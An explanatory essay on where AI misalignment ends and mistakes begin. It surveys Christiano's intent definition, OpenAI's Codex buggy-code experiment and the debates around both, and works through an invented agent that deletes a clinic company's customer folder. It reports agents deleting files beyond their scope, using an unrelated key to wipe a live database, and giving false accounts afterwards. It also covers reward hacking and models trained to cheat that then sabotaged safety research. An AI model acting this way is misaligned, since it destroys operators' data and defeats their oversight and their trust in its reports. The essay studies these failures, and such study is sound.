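# Alignment failures and competence failures in AI: where misalignment ends and mistakes begin

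## Two ways an AI system can fail its operators

An AI system fails its operator, the person or organisation whose wishes it should serve, when it does something the operator did not want. AI safety researchers distinguish two sources of failure. An *alignment failure* happens because the system is not trying to do what its operator wants. A *competence failure*, or mistake, happens because the system lacks the skill, knowledge or information to do what it is trying to do. Similarly, a bookkeeper can lose a firm's money by adding up a column wrongly or by moving the money to a private account, and the firm will treat the two cases differently even if it loses the same amount.

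Many researchers reserve the word "misalignment" for alignment failures. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) calls a system aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants. Other writers use the word more broadly. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a system as misaligned whenever its behaviour diverges from what developers or users intended. Its everyday example is a chatbot that misses the point and advises someone to walk to a car wash. But the primer classes ordinary errors, such as invented facts, separately as reliability failures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, makes a similar division, discussing fabricated facts and faulty code under "reliability challenges" and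 misaligned systems under "loss of control".

The narrower usage depends on being able to say what a piece of software is trying to do, which takes some knowledge of how developers make these systems.

### From imitating text to earning reward

Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. According to a teaching page from BYU-Idaho, an American university, the weights are random when the first stage of training begins. The model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next word. The training software then compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. It repeats this billions of times. According to Bengio and colleagues, the text comes from across the internet, and the work takes weeks or months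 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers call this stage pre-training and its product a base model.

By default, a base model only continues text. The University of New Mexico illustrates this with a message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base model continues the message, while a model with further training answers it as an assistant would. But *The persona selection model*, from Claude developer Anthropic, explains that anyone can get a rudimentary assistant out of a base model without changing its weights, by writing the prompt as a dialogue so that the most likely continuation is a reply. Researchers therefore distinguish a system's *capability*, meaning what it can do when properly prompted or trained, from what it does by default.

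The second stage, post-training, changes the default. Developers train the model further on selected examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score called the *reward*, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score may come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The reward is a number that determines which way the software moves the weights. The word can mislead, because the model does not collect its reward as a worker collects wages.

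### How training leaves aims that nobody chose

A system has a *goal*, as the term is used here, if its actions steer towards some outcome across many different situations. Developers do not write such goals into a language model. Anthropic describes AI assistants as "grown", meaning that developers choose the texts and the scoring, and training keeps whatever dispositions score well. Suppose the scoring checks only whether code passes its tests. A disposition to write correct code will score well, but so will a disposition to get the tests to pass by any means available, including editing them. When both get the same score, training does not select the honest disposition over the other.

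Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a model can end up with a goal its developers did not intend. First, the score used in training may be an imperfect measure of what the developers care about. In one experiment they cite, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making more of the answers correct. When a model raises its reward without doing what its developers intended, researchers call it *reward hacking*. Second, even if the scoring has no flaw, a model may draw the wrong general lesson from examples that fit several lessons equally well.

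Christiano argues that a trained system does not necessarily want what its training rewarded, and gives humans as an example. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that a person's motive is to maximise it. People want food, company, sleep and many other things, some of which helped their ancestors to have children. By the same reasoning, knowing everything a developer rewarded would not be enough to tell us what the resulting system is trying to do.

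Some experimental evidence supports the worry that unchosen aims can go well beyond the behaviour that training rewarded. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating its reward and then trained it in real programming environments. Models that learn such tricks can drift into deception and sabotage. Anthropic's own account adds that when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that this happens because pre-training teaches a model to simulate many kinds of character, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, rewarding the assistant for cheating is evidence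 about what sort of character it is, so the model also takes on the other traits of a cheat. This explanation fits the odd finding that the wider hostility disappeared when the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training. Anthropic is unsure how complete the theory is, but the experimental result does not depend on it. Because the researchers brought about the cheating on purpose, however, the result provides little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

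Developers repair faulty scoring when they find it. But Christiano, who invented the method of training on human ratings, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help only for the next few generations of models (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

### Agents, and what they delete

When a chatbot gets something wrong, it displays a wrong answer that a person still has to act on. An *AI agent* takes actions itself. It consists of a language model, tools such as a file editor, web browser or command line, and a program that operates the tools for the model. A user gives the agent a task in ordinary language. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that this loop can repeat hundreds of times in one session,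 with the agent having the same access to the machine as the user.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files. In 207 of them there was confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Deletions made up 39% of these harmful cases; most of the rest involved overwritten files. Where a report showed how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% gave a false account of events. These are complaints that people chose to publish, so they cannot show how often agents do such things. They are more useful for the variety of causes:

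- In 76 of the 290 reports the agent pursued a different goal from the user's. One user asked for files to go into an archive and the agent deleted them.
- In 50 it understood the task but stretched its scope. Told to delete only the files it had created, one agent deleted all the project's code.
- In 27 it used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to remove a file named "~", which is also the shorthand for a user's home directory, and erased the home directory.
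- In 38 it ignored an explicit instruction.

A report can count under more than one cause. "Wrong goal" here means that the action did not match the request, however the mismatch came about.

The requests behind such losses are often harmless. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, found that when a task had no clear limits, agents treated source files and backups as disposable and deleted broadly. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that an AI asked to renumber pages had deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago, who recovered them from an online copy.

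In September 2026, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a developer had an agent rebuild a test copy of his project and told it to leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 folders that were pointers to his working files. The agent did not recognise them as pointers, followed them, and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes. Some 7,300 of those were due for deletion anyway, but the other 48,218 were his working files. Ten earlier tasks of the same kind had gone without trouble.

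In April, an agent working for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, had a problem with its login details in a test environment. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete some cloud storage, which turned out to hold the live customer database. The cloud provider later restored the data. When the founder asked what had happened, the agent wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." This is weak evidence that carelessness led to the deletion, because the agent wrote it on request, and agents produce explanations in the same way as the rest of their text.

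### The deleted folder

An invented case avoids that difficulty, because its facts are fixed in advance.

A company that sells booking software to dental clinics runs an AI agent on its servers. An engineer tells the agent to "clear out old test files before tonight's release". The agent lists the folders and deletes those that look like leftovers. One of them has "test" and "old" in its name but holds the records of current customers. A colleague had loaded real data into it months earlier to try out an import tool, and the support team has looked customers up there ever since. There is no backup. The company is the operator, and the engineer speaks for it. The developer is a different firm, which trained the model, and nobody at either firm wanted the records deleted.

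What differs from one version to the next is how the agent came to delete the folder.

1. **Nothing available to the agent showed that the folder was in use.** The records looked just like the made-up customers in the other test folders, and no document or log within its reach mentioned the support team.
2. **A note said that the folder was in use, and the agent did not look.** The note sat one level up, in a file that the agent had permission to read and never opened.
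3. **The agent suspected that the folder was in use, and did not ask.** It had come across a log entry showing that someone opened the folder that morning. The engineer was at her desk and could have answered in a minute.
4. **The agent knew that the folder was in use, and wanted the task to count as done.** It had read the note. A script marks the clean-up as complete only when no folder with "test" in its name remains, and the agent deleted the folder to satisfy the script.
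5. **The agent knew that the folder was in use, and judged deletion better for the company.** It had read the note, and concluded that a loose copy of customer data was a danger if attackers ever broke in, and that the company would be better off without it.
6. **The deletion was a random slip.** The agent had read the note and put the folder on its list of things to keep, then wrote the wrong folder name into the delete command. On a second run, with the same instruction and the same files, it would delete the right one.

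The slip in version 6 is possible because language models usually choose among likely next words partly by chance, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Saying that the agent "knew" about the support team means that it had received the information and used it in later steps. Saying that it "wanted" the task to count as done means that its choices steered towards that result. Neither word implies that the agent is conscious. Bengio and colleagues likewise define deception and similar capabilities purely by a system's outputs and their effects.

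In all six versions, the company loses the same records and the same clinics call in the morning. Which of the six are cases of misalignment?

Many researchers distinguish misalignment from mistakes because they think the two need different remedies and pose different dangers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, leaves mistakes largely to standard safety engineering, such as testing, and builds its own strategy around misuse and misalignment. It also judges severe harm from an AI's mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misalignment.

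## The definition by intent: trying to do what the operator wants

For Christiano, whether deleting the folder counts as misalignment depends on the agent's motive. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* defines an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The alignment problem, in this sense, is how to build powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators. It does not include working out which action is right. An aligned AI would try to work that out and, like a person, might fail.

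Christiano later settled on the name *intent alignment* for this property and used it in a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. Under this definition, incompetence alone never makes a system misaligned, however much damage the system causes.

### The well-meaning assistant

Christiano's model is a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. He would call this person aligned with H, and would say the same of an AI that stood in a similar relationship to its operator. But the assistant need not be perfect, and he lists four ways in which they may fall short:

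- They may misunderstand an instruction, or be wrong about what H wants at a particular moment.
- They may not know enough about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect. For example, they book a hotel without knowing about the building site next door.
- They may not know enough about H to see that a side effect is bad. They know about the building site, but not that H is a light sleeper.
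- They may build an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one.

The last item is there because advanced AI systems may help build other AI systems. If a well-meaning system produced a successor with harmful aims, the successor would be misaligned, but the original system would only have made a mistake, though possibly an enormous one.

An assistant who knew everything about H would less often be wrong about what H wants, and so would do the job better. But Christiano says that this would not make them more aligned, because he uses "alignment" to refer only to motives.

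He then gives an example. A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the sentence "A is trying to do what H wants". On the *de dicto* reading (Latin for "about what is said"), the sentence is true, because A's aim is to get whatever H wants and A just has a false belief about which fruit that is. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), it is false, because the particular thing H wants is oranges and A isn't trying to get them. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so he calls the shopping trip aligned.

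An assistant can also pass on the de re reading and fail on the de dicto one. Suppose another assistant buys oranges because the shop pays it a commission on them. It is trying to get the thing H wants, so it passes on the de re reading, but only by luck. If H stopped wanting oranges, it would keep buying them, whereas the assistant with the apples would change course as soon as it learned of its mistake. I think the main attraction of the de dicto reading is that it picks out the systems that more information would correct.

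The de dicto reading can also excuse too much. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected to the definition with the example of inverse reinforcement learning, in which software watches what people do, infers the goals that would explain it, and then pursues those goals. If the software's built-in assumptions about people are wrong, it may infer a goal that has nothing to do with theirs, yet it could still be described as trying to do what they want and merely being mistaken about what that is. Kosoy doubted that anyone could say where being wrong about the user's wishes ends and pursuing something unrelated begins. She concluded that intent alignment depends partly on how an observer interprets the algorithm. A partial answer is to ask whether evidence about the users would lead the software to revise its goal. If it would, "mistaken" is a fair description. If no evidence could, there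 is little reason to say that the software was ever aiming at what the users want.

### Reasons for the narrow reading, and its vagueness

Christiano accepts that a broader definition, or the de re reading, would be defensible. He likes them less because they include many subproblems that he considers much less urgent and that are likely to need totally different techniques from the urgent part. For example, teaching an assistant which fruit H likes is a different task from getting it to care what H likes.

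Christiano explained his case for urgency more fully in the interview, when Filan asked why a misaligned AI would be so much worse than a bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison reasonable except for the numbers. If machines come to do nearly all the important thinking, it will be as if there were ten bad employees for every human being. People could not easily take the work back, because nothing else would do it as efficiently and the systems might by then control the means of reassigning it. He guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse, on average over the ways things might go. The argument behind this estimate explains why he singles out motive, since well-meaning but incompetent systems would make many mistakes but would have no reason to resist correction.

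He calls the definition "extremely imprecise", but expects it to correspond to some more precise concept, which may become clear only after significant progress. The word "trying" is difficult because nobody knows quite how to apply ideas such as intention and motive to an AI system, and the objective that training optimised is not a reliable guide to them. He finds "what H wants" even more problematic, and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

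He also notes that it may make no sense to ask whether an assistant is aligned with H if its capability is too low for it to recognise H or communicate with H. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, illustrate the difficulty. Failed sensors sent false readings to a flight-control program, which repeatedly pushed the nose down, and more than 300 people died. The program responded to those readings as its designers had built it to. Nothing in it represented what anyone wanted, so if we say that it was trying to keep the aircraft safe and made a mistake, "trying" describes only its designers' purpose. The word fits the clean-up agent better, because the agent can read an instruction, infer what the engineer means and ask her.

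### A disputed word

Christiano's usage was not the only one, even in 2018. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace the phrase "AI alignment" to work from around 2016 on the risks of very advanced AI, much of it from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, recalls that MIRI coordinated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to introduce the term as a replacement for "Friendly AI". The older name made the problem sound like purely one of giving a machine good values, and MIRI wanted a neutral word for the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to direct. In Bensinger's account, Russell and later Christiano meant something narrower.

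Arbital, a reference site to which MIRI researchers contributed, defined alignment very broadly, as the whole research topic of developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written extensively on AI risk, argued in the comments on Christiano's post that this sense came first and should have priority. He feared that many readers would misunderstand someone who called alignment the most urgent problem or said they were optimistic about it.

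Christiano replied that an early MIRI text had called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which he thought was basically his own definition. Dai disagreed, partly because of the word "reliably". He thought most people would say that an assistant who correctly buys oranges pursues beneficial goals more reliably than one who buys apples. In other words, they would read MIRI's phrase de re.

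Christiano had only recently switched from "the AI control problem", a term he used following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to "alignment", after other people objected to the earlier name. The two terms differ slightly in scope. Locking an AI with the wrong preferences in a very secure box is a way to cope with the control problem, but it does nothing to align the AI.

Bensinger has since given up on getting everyone to use "alignment" in one way, and suggests saying which kind is meant. He contrasts intent alignment with *outcome alignment*, which means that an AI's effects in the world match what is good. The agent that deletes the clinics' records fails at outcome alignment in all six versions. Bensinger argues that the concept is worth keeping because people ultimately care about outcomes, and researchers who concentrate on a neater property may lose sight of them.

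He acknowledges that outcome alignment does not separate work on alignment from work on capability, because almost any gain in skill improves outcomes. To separate them again, he suggests treating research as closer to capability work if it helps to bring about outcomes that take more thinking to achieve, and closer to alignment work if it leads to more desirable outcomes at the same level of difficulty. An agent that learned to trace every user of every folder would be an advance in capability, while an agent that began using its existing skills for the company's benefit instead of to satisfy a script would be an advance in alignment. So even someone who starts from outcomes needs something like the line between alignment and competence to say what kind of progress a piece of research has made.

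### Misalignment as any unwanted result

Other writers use "misalignment" for nearly any failure. Jha and colleagues describe a concept of alignment they call Task Reliability, under which a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent outputs possible, so every mistake counts as misalignment. They find a version of this concept in the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, where untruthful, toxic or simply unhelpful outputs show that a model is not aligned with its users.

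*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 working sessions between programmers and AI agents, uses "misalignment" to mean an observable breakdown that the programmer had to correct. It distinguishes failing to carry out an explicit instruction from failing to infer what the programmer meant, but does not consider why the agent failed. The study counts a case only if the programmer objects in the conversation, so all six versions of the booking company example could count if the engineer complained to the agent about the deleted folder, but none would if nobody noticed the loss. This is a sensible way to measure how much trouble agents cause their users, but it cannot show whether a failure came from a dangerous motive or a misreading.

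*ConflictBench* (2026) puts AI systems through interactive scenarios in which protecting a human can conflict with the system's own preservation. When a system fails the task, a grader decides whether the cause was its values or its limited capability. If the system wants to save the human but is too limited or confused to do so, the grader is instructed to record an alignment success. This rule applies Christiano's definition. The grader works from the system's written reasoning and actions, so the score's accuracy depends on how well that reasoning reflects what the system was trying to do.

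Policy documents vary in the same way. The CSIS primer uses the word in the looser sense, while Bengio and colleagues call systems misaligned when their goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society more broadly. Like Christiano's, this definition is based on goals, but it is wider because it includes society. A system that faithfully helped its operator commit fraud would be intent-aligned with the operator but misaligned by this definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists "misalignment with human intent" and "lack of performance reliability" as separate sources of risk, according to a summary by the law firm BCLP.

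Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to inferring misalignment from bad results. An intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Unless someone decides which of these counts before the outcome is known, almost any harm can be called "unintended" afterwards, and "misaligned" becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. He draws a comparison with negligence law, where a court judges an action by what was knowable at the time. He also imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time could reasonably have called its work aligned. If transformers later did severe harm to society, a definition by consequences would make the old system misaligned, though nothing about it had changed.

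This is a strong objection to judging by results alone, but it also affects the definition by intent. The engineer's instruction, read literally, covered a folder with "test" and "old" in its name. She had no particular intention about that folder because she did not know what was in it. Anyone who says she did not want it deleted is already using the last of Großmann's four meanings, the outcome she would have endorsed.

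Different uses of "alignment" can also lead researchers to conflicting priorities. Jha and colleagues distinguish harms caused by a system's incompetence from harms caused by a competent system serving the wrong ends. Someone worried about misinformation will want models that invent fewer facts, but someone worried about an AI takeover may object that this improvement makes a misaligned system more capable unless it comes with specific safeguards. Both could say they favour alignment. Jha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing these concerns, so regulators have little guidance on what to test when auditing a model for alignment.

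### Two ways to divide the problem

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave one of the clearest defences of the narrow definition in a comment on Christiano's post. He discussed how to divide the task of building AI systems that do what we want. One way is to split it into *definition* and *optimization*, first specifying the behaviour you want and then working out how to get it. He read Christiano as proposing a split into *motivation* and *competence* instead, where one part is to build a system that is trying to do what we want and the other is to make it competent enough to succeed.

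The split into definition and optimization has a well-developed mathematical form, the expected utility maximiser. A utility function U gives every possible outcome o a number. For each action a, the system estimates the probability of each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's number and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The agent then takes the action with the highest total. In version 4 of the deleted folder, the clean-up script works like a crude utility function, with a value of 1 if no folder with "test" in its name remains and 0 otherwise. Deleting the customer records raises the total, and the function includes no penalty for deleting them. The agent is excellent at optimizing a wrongly defined function. An engineer who thought in these terms could find the fault by reading the script before running any agent.

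Dividing the problem this way also shows why small errors in a definition can matter so much. Shah cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what you care about once someone optimizes for it. A better optimizer will exploit any gap between the measure and the goal more thoroughly. But the approach treats the definition as something to settle first, so it does not easily accommodate a system that does not yet know what its operator wants and finds out by talking to them.

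The split into motivation and competence handles such a system easily, since anyone trying to help has a reason to find out what help is wanted. Shah adds that people already seem capable of the right motivation, since we can easily imagine someone who sincerely tries to help, but not someone who works out the best possible behaviour for another person's goals. This shows that such motivation is possible, but not that training on scores will produce it.

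He also expects a well-motivated system's incompetence to cause small problems more often than large ones. Size here is relative to human extinction, so even harm as serious as the 737 MAX crashes counts as small. He allows for exceptions, such as a well-meaning system that builds an unaligned successor.

Shah also listed drawbacks. The split is informal, and at the time researchers had done little work based on it. Many of them would also argue that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave like an expected utility maximiser, which would bring back the problems of writing a good utility function. Shah did not find that argument compelling.

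The split can also hide where a bad aim came from. It is correct to say that the agent in version 4 had the wrong motive, but this draws no attention to the script. Dai objected that the split makes everything outside motivation look less important. He thought some problems on the competence side were crucial and urgent, including helping people to understand their own values. Christiano partly agreed. He replied that it was bad to use a definition to set research priorities implicitly, and that he should not have given urgency and different techniques as reasons for his definition. He still thought motivation was the most urgent part, but wanted to argue for that separately. The narrow definition can still be defended on the more modest ground that motives and skills are different things and it helps to be able to discuss them one at a time.

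### The six versions of the deleted folder

Version 1 easily passes Christiano's test. The agent was trying to clear out leftovers for the company, and nothing it could have read showed that this folder was in use. The agent is like the assistant who does not know about the building site.

In version 2 the agent had permission to read the note but never opened the file. It still meets the definition if it left the file unread because it misjudged what was worth checking, since the definition requires only that A is trying, and knowing where to look is a skill. One might object that Christiano's assistant is trying their *hardest* and that someone doing so would have looked, but the definition itself doesn't require trying one's hardest. The agent would fail if it had avoided the note so as not to find a reason to stop.

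Version 6, the random slip, counts as aligned because of Christiano's general statement that alignment concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. It does not match any of the four imperfections on his list. An assistant who misreads an instruction or overlooks a side effect has a false or incomplete picture of the situation, while this agent had the right picture and the right plan but wrote the wrong name.

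Version 4 fails on either reading of the definition. To satisfy the script, the agent deleted a folder it knew was in use. It was trying neither to do whatever the company wanted nor to do the particular thing the company wanted, which was to remove the junk and keep the records. If the agent had believed that the script expressed what the company really wanted, this would have been a misunderstanding like the one about apples, and the agent would pass.

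In version 3 the agent suspected that the folder was in use and deleted it without asking, so whether it was aligned under this definition depends on what counts as trying. Christiano expects an aligned AI to weigh the importance of a decision against the annoyance of a question, and allows that it may weigh them badly. If the agent thought that an interruption would bother the engineer more than a small risk to an old folder, it was trying to serve her and misjudged what she would prefer. If it cared more about finishing than about whether its suspicion was right, it was only partly trying to do what she wanted. The definition does not specify how much trying is enough, or whether an agent is aligned when its wish to help competes with another aim.

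How version 5 is classified depends on what the company wants. The agent deleted the folder to protect the company's security. If "what H wants" means what is good for H, the agent was trying to provide it and may simply have been wrong about the risks. Christiano gives this reading some support in the comments, where he says he uses "want" for an idealised notion that is hard to define. But his definition refers to what H wants A *to do*, which is narrower. An employer may want her elderly parents looked after without wanting her accountant to do it. Similarly, a company can want its data kept safe without wanting a clean-up agent to destroy records on its own judgement.

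According to a suggestion in a later exchange between Shah and Kosoy, it is hard to argue that an AI is intent-aligned if it takes an irreversible action that it can predict its user would forbid. Deleting the folder was irreversible because there was no backup, so the agent fails this test if it expected the engineer to say no. If it sincerely expected her to agree, there is a stronger case that it made a mistake.

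## The definition by ability: failing at what the system could have done

Christiano's definition depends on what a system is trying to do, which is difficult to establish for a language model. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI proposed a substitute that an experimenter could test. They called a system misaligned if it could have done what the user wanted but did not, and incompetent if it could not have done it.

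### OpenAI's definition

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) study Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. They begin their analysis of alignment with Christiano's definition and point out that it is unclear how far a model like Codex has intentions at all. They still think Codex is better described as trying to continue a program in the style of what came before than as trying to help the user, because it learned by predicting the next piece of text. If so, we should expect Codex to follow confused code with more confused code, even when it is able to write good code.

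They call a model misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and two conditions hold:

- the model could have produced A, and
- it can tell the cases in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B.

The capability may be latent, meaning that the model does not show it by default. Chen and colleagues give two ways to establish that a model has it. One is to get the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, editing the model's internals, or training it on far less data than pre-training used. The other is to show that the model succeeds at another task that requires doing the original one. Their definition gives a sufficient condition for misalignment, so a model that does not meet it may still be misaligned in some other way.

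The requirement that the model be able to tell situations apart excludes cases where it could not have known what the user wanted. In version 1 of the deleted folder example, the agent could have left the folder alone, but nothing it had access to distinguished the folder from junk, so the deletion is still a mistake. Versions 3 and 4 are alignment failures, and so is version 5 if the agent could have predicted that the company would want to keep its records.

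OpenAI's definition differs from Christiano's on versions 2 and 6. The agent in version 2 could have opened the note, and the agent in version 6 had already put the right folder on its list of things to keep. Under Christiano's definition, both failures could be honest mistakes. But both agents failed at something they were apparently able to do, so they seem to count as misaligned under OpenAI's definition.

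Jan Leike, who also worked on the Codex paper, puts the idea more simply in the essay *What is the alignment problem?* A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Every failure is then a failure of capability, alignment or both. He admits that the two are hard to separate in practice, because it is difficult to prove that a system could do something it does not do. When a customer service representative fails to answer a question, the caller cannot easily tell whether the representative doesn't know the answer or has been told by their employer not to give it.

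### The buggy-code experiment

Chen and colleagues tested their prediction on a set of short Python problems, each with a written description and automatic tests. For 30 problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a single wrong character or a count off by one. They then gave Codex models of several sizes all 158 problems in the evaluation. Before each problem, the prompt contained three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs.

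Codex models wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling the models to write correct code helped a little but did not fix the problem. They also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones.

Codex's performance after correct examples is the evidence that it could write better code. There is less evidence that it could tell when the user wanted correct code. Chen and colleagues simply assume that someone could easily train the model to detect the instruction. They also consider a rival explanation, that the buggy examples were so unfamiliar that the model could not write good code after them. They think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs.

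Rohin Shah liked the experiment and wrote in his Alignment Newsletter that it captures what people expect of dangerously misaligned systems, namely that they will "know" how to do what we want but won't be "motivated" to do it. He suggested that the gap grew with model size because larger models are better at picking up the correlation between earlier and later bugs.

The most similar later test put the bug in the unfinished function instead. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave models the first part of a function to finish. In the buggy condition, they had reversed one operator in that part, for example changing a plus to a minus. The table shows the share of single attempts that passed the tests.

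| Model and number of weights | Correct beginning | No beginning | Buggy beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million | 43.0% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9% | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6% | 6.9% | 1.0% |

In both families the gap between correct and buggy beginnings is wider for the larger model, as it was for Codex. But this is weaker evidence of misalignment than the original experiment gave, because the bug made the task harder. The model had to work around a bug in the function it was completing, which Dinh and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult or even infeasible. The bugs in the Codex examples were in other functions, so the model could have ignored them.

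*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on real bugs from the history of Java projects. Each model was given the code leading up to a line that programmers had once got wrong, and had to write the line. GPT-4 got it right 12.27% of the time, compared with 29.85% for ordinary code. On average, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones. Since the models saw only the code before the bug, these matches look more like memory of the old version than imitation of errors in the prompt. Lines that programmers once got wrong may be harder than average, so the lower score does not show that the models could have done better.

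The newer paper *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) makes a very similar comparison but interprets it differently. It measures how well models that handle both images and text do a task when they are given correct answers to the preliminary steps, corrupted answers, or no answers. It calls performance with corrupted answers the model's "resilience capability". On this view, a model that goes wrong after bad input lacks the skill of resisting it. Chen and colleagues would say that a model with the same pattern of scores had the skill and did not use it, and the scores alone cannot show which description is right.

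### Which output counts as A?

Beth Barnes, a co-author of the Codex paper, proposed turning the definition into a standard measure of how often a model obviously does worse than it can. Human labellers would work from lists of what models can do, such as writing to a requested length, and what they cannot, such as reliably getting facts right. They would count an output as obviously misaligned if, for instance, the model gave a wrong answer but showed in another context that it could give the right one. They would also count an output if rewording the prompt produced a better one, unless the new wording would have helped a human too, since it might then have added information about the task.

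Barnes hoped labellers could pick out the cases where it was clear whether a model was trying its best, and gradually reduce the number of ambiguous ones, though she did not expect them to be able to tell in general. She also suggested a way to test whether a model can tell what users want. Researchers would train it on a small set of labels to judge whether an output met the user's intent, and then count how often it judged its own outputs to be failures.

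Joe Collman objected that the definition does not work on any reading of A and B. Suppose first that A and B are particular outputs, such as two long pieces of code. The model would then have to be able to write exactly the code in A, and to tell whether the user wants exactly that code or exactly the code in B. Hardly any model would meet this condition, even when it was plainly holding back.

Suppose instead that A and B are properties, such as "working code" and "buggy code". The user prefers working code only if all else is equal, and may also want it to be short, clear and free of profanity. A model that writes a buggy but very readable program may have struck the best balance it could, so failing on one property does not make it misaligned. Collman thought one would have to show that the model could have done better overall on what the user cares about, and that it understood how the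 user weighs those things.

Barnes replied that she meant properties and agreed that the definition contains an unstated "all else being equal". Ideally, A would be the best answer according to the user and B any worse answer, but narrower categories are easier to analyse. Collman thought the buggy-code example would probably still meet the stricter standard, which seems right because nobody suggested that the buggy programs were better in some other respect. His objection matters more for open-ended work. An agent that clears out a server has to balance speed, thoroughness, caution and the number of questions it asks, and an observer can always find one it could have handled better.

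Another objection raised in discussion of Barnes's proposal was to inferring one ability from another. An outside observer can't know that a model had to do X to do Y, because it may have done Y another way. Even if it did X internally, it may be unable to output the result. Barnes agreed that the inference needs assumptions about what happens inside the model. She compared the second difficulty to people's subconscious knowledge, which they can act on but can't report.

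### Is a text predictor misaligned when it predicts text?

One reader of Shah's newsletter objected to calling Codex misaligned. The reader argued that Codex was built to find the most probable continuation, so when it continues buggy code with buggy code, it is doing what it was trained to do. Skilled users of such models know this and write their prompts accordingly.

Shah answered that he did not care what the model was trained for, only whether it solved his problem. Systems that exploit a badly designed reward are also doing what they were trained to do, and researchers routinely call them misaligned. He added that by "not motivated" he meant only that Codex was not motivated to help, not that it was motivated to do something else. The reader eventually agreed that "misalignment" was the right word, but still thought it important that a model might have no motives of its own, because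 it would then have no harmful ones and a user could redirect it by changing the prompt.

I would side with Shah on the word, but that means accepting a definition that covers systems that merely have the wrong default as well as systems that pursue aims of their own. Christiano was worried about the second group. The base model that continued the overwhelmed worker's message could have given advice with a different prompt, so it may well meet OpenAI's definition, along with almost every other base model.

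### Ability depends on trying

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the most careful account of what it means for a model to have an ability. They argue that a model can do X if, roughly, it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. On this account, the definition by ability still depends on what a system is trying to do, even though it was meant to avoid that question.

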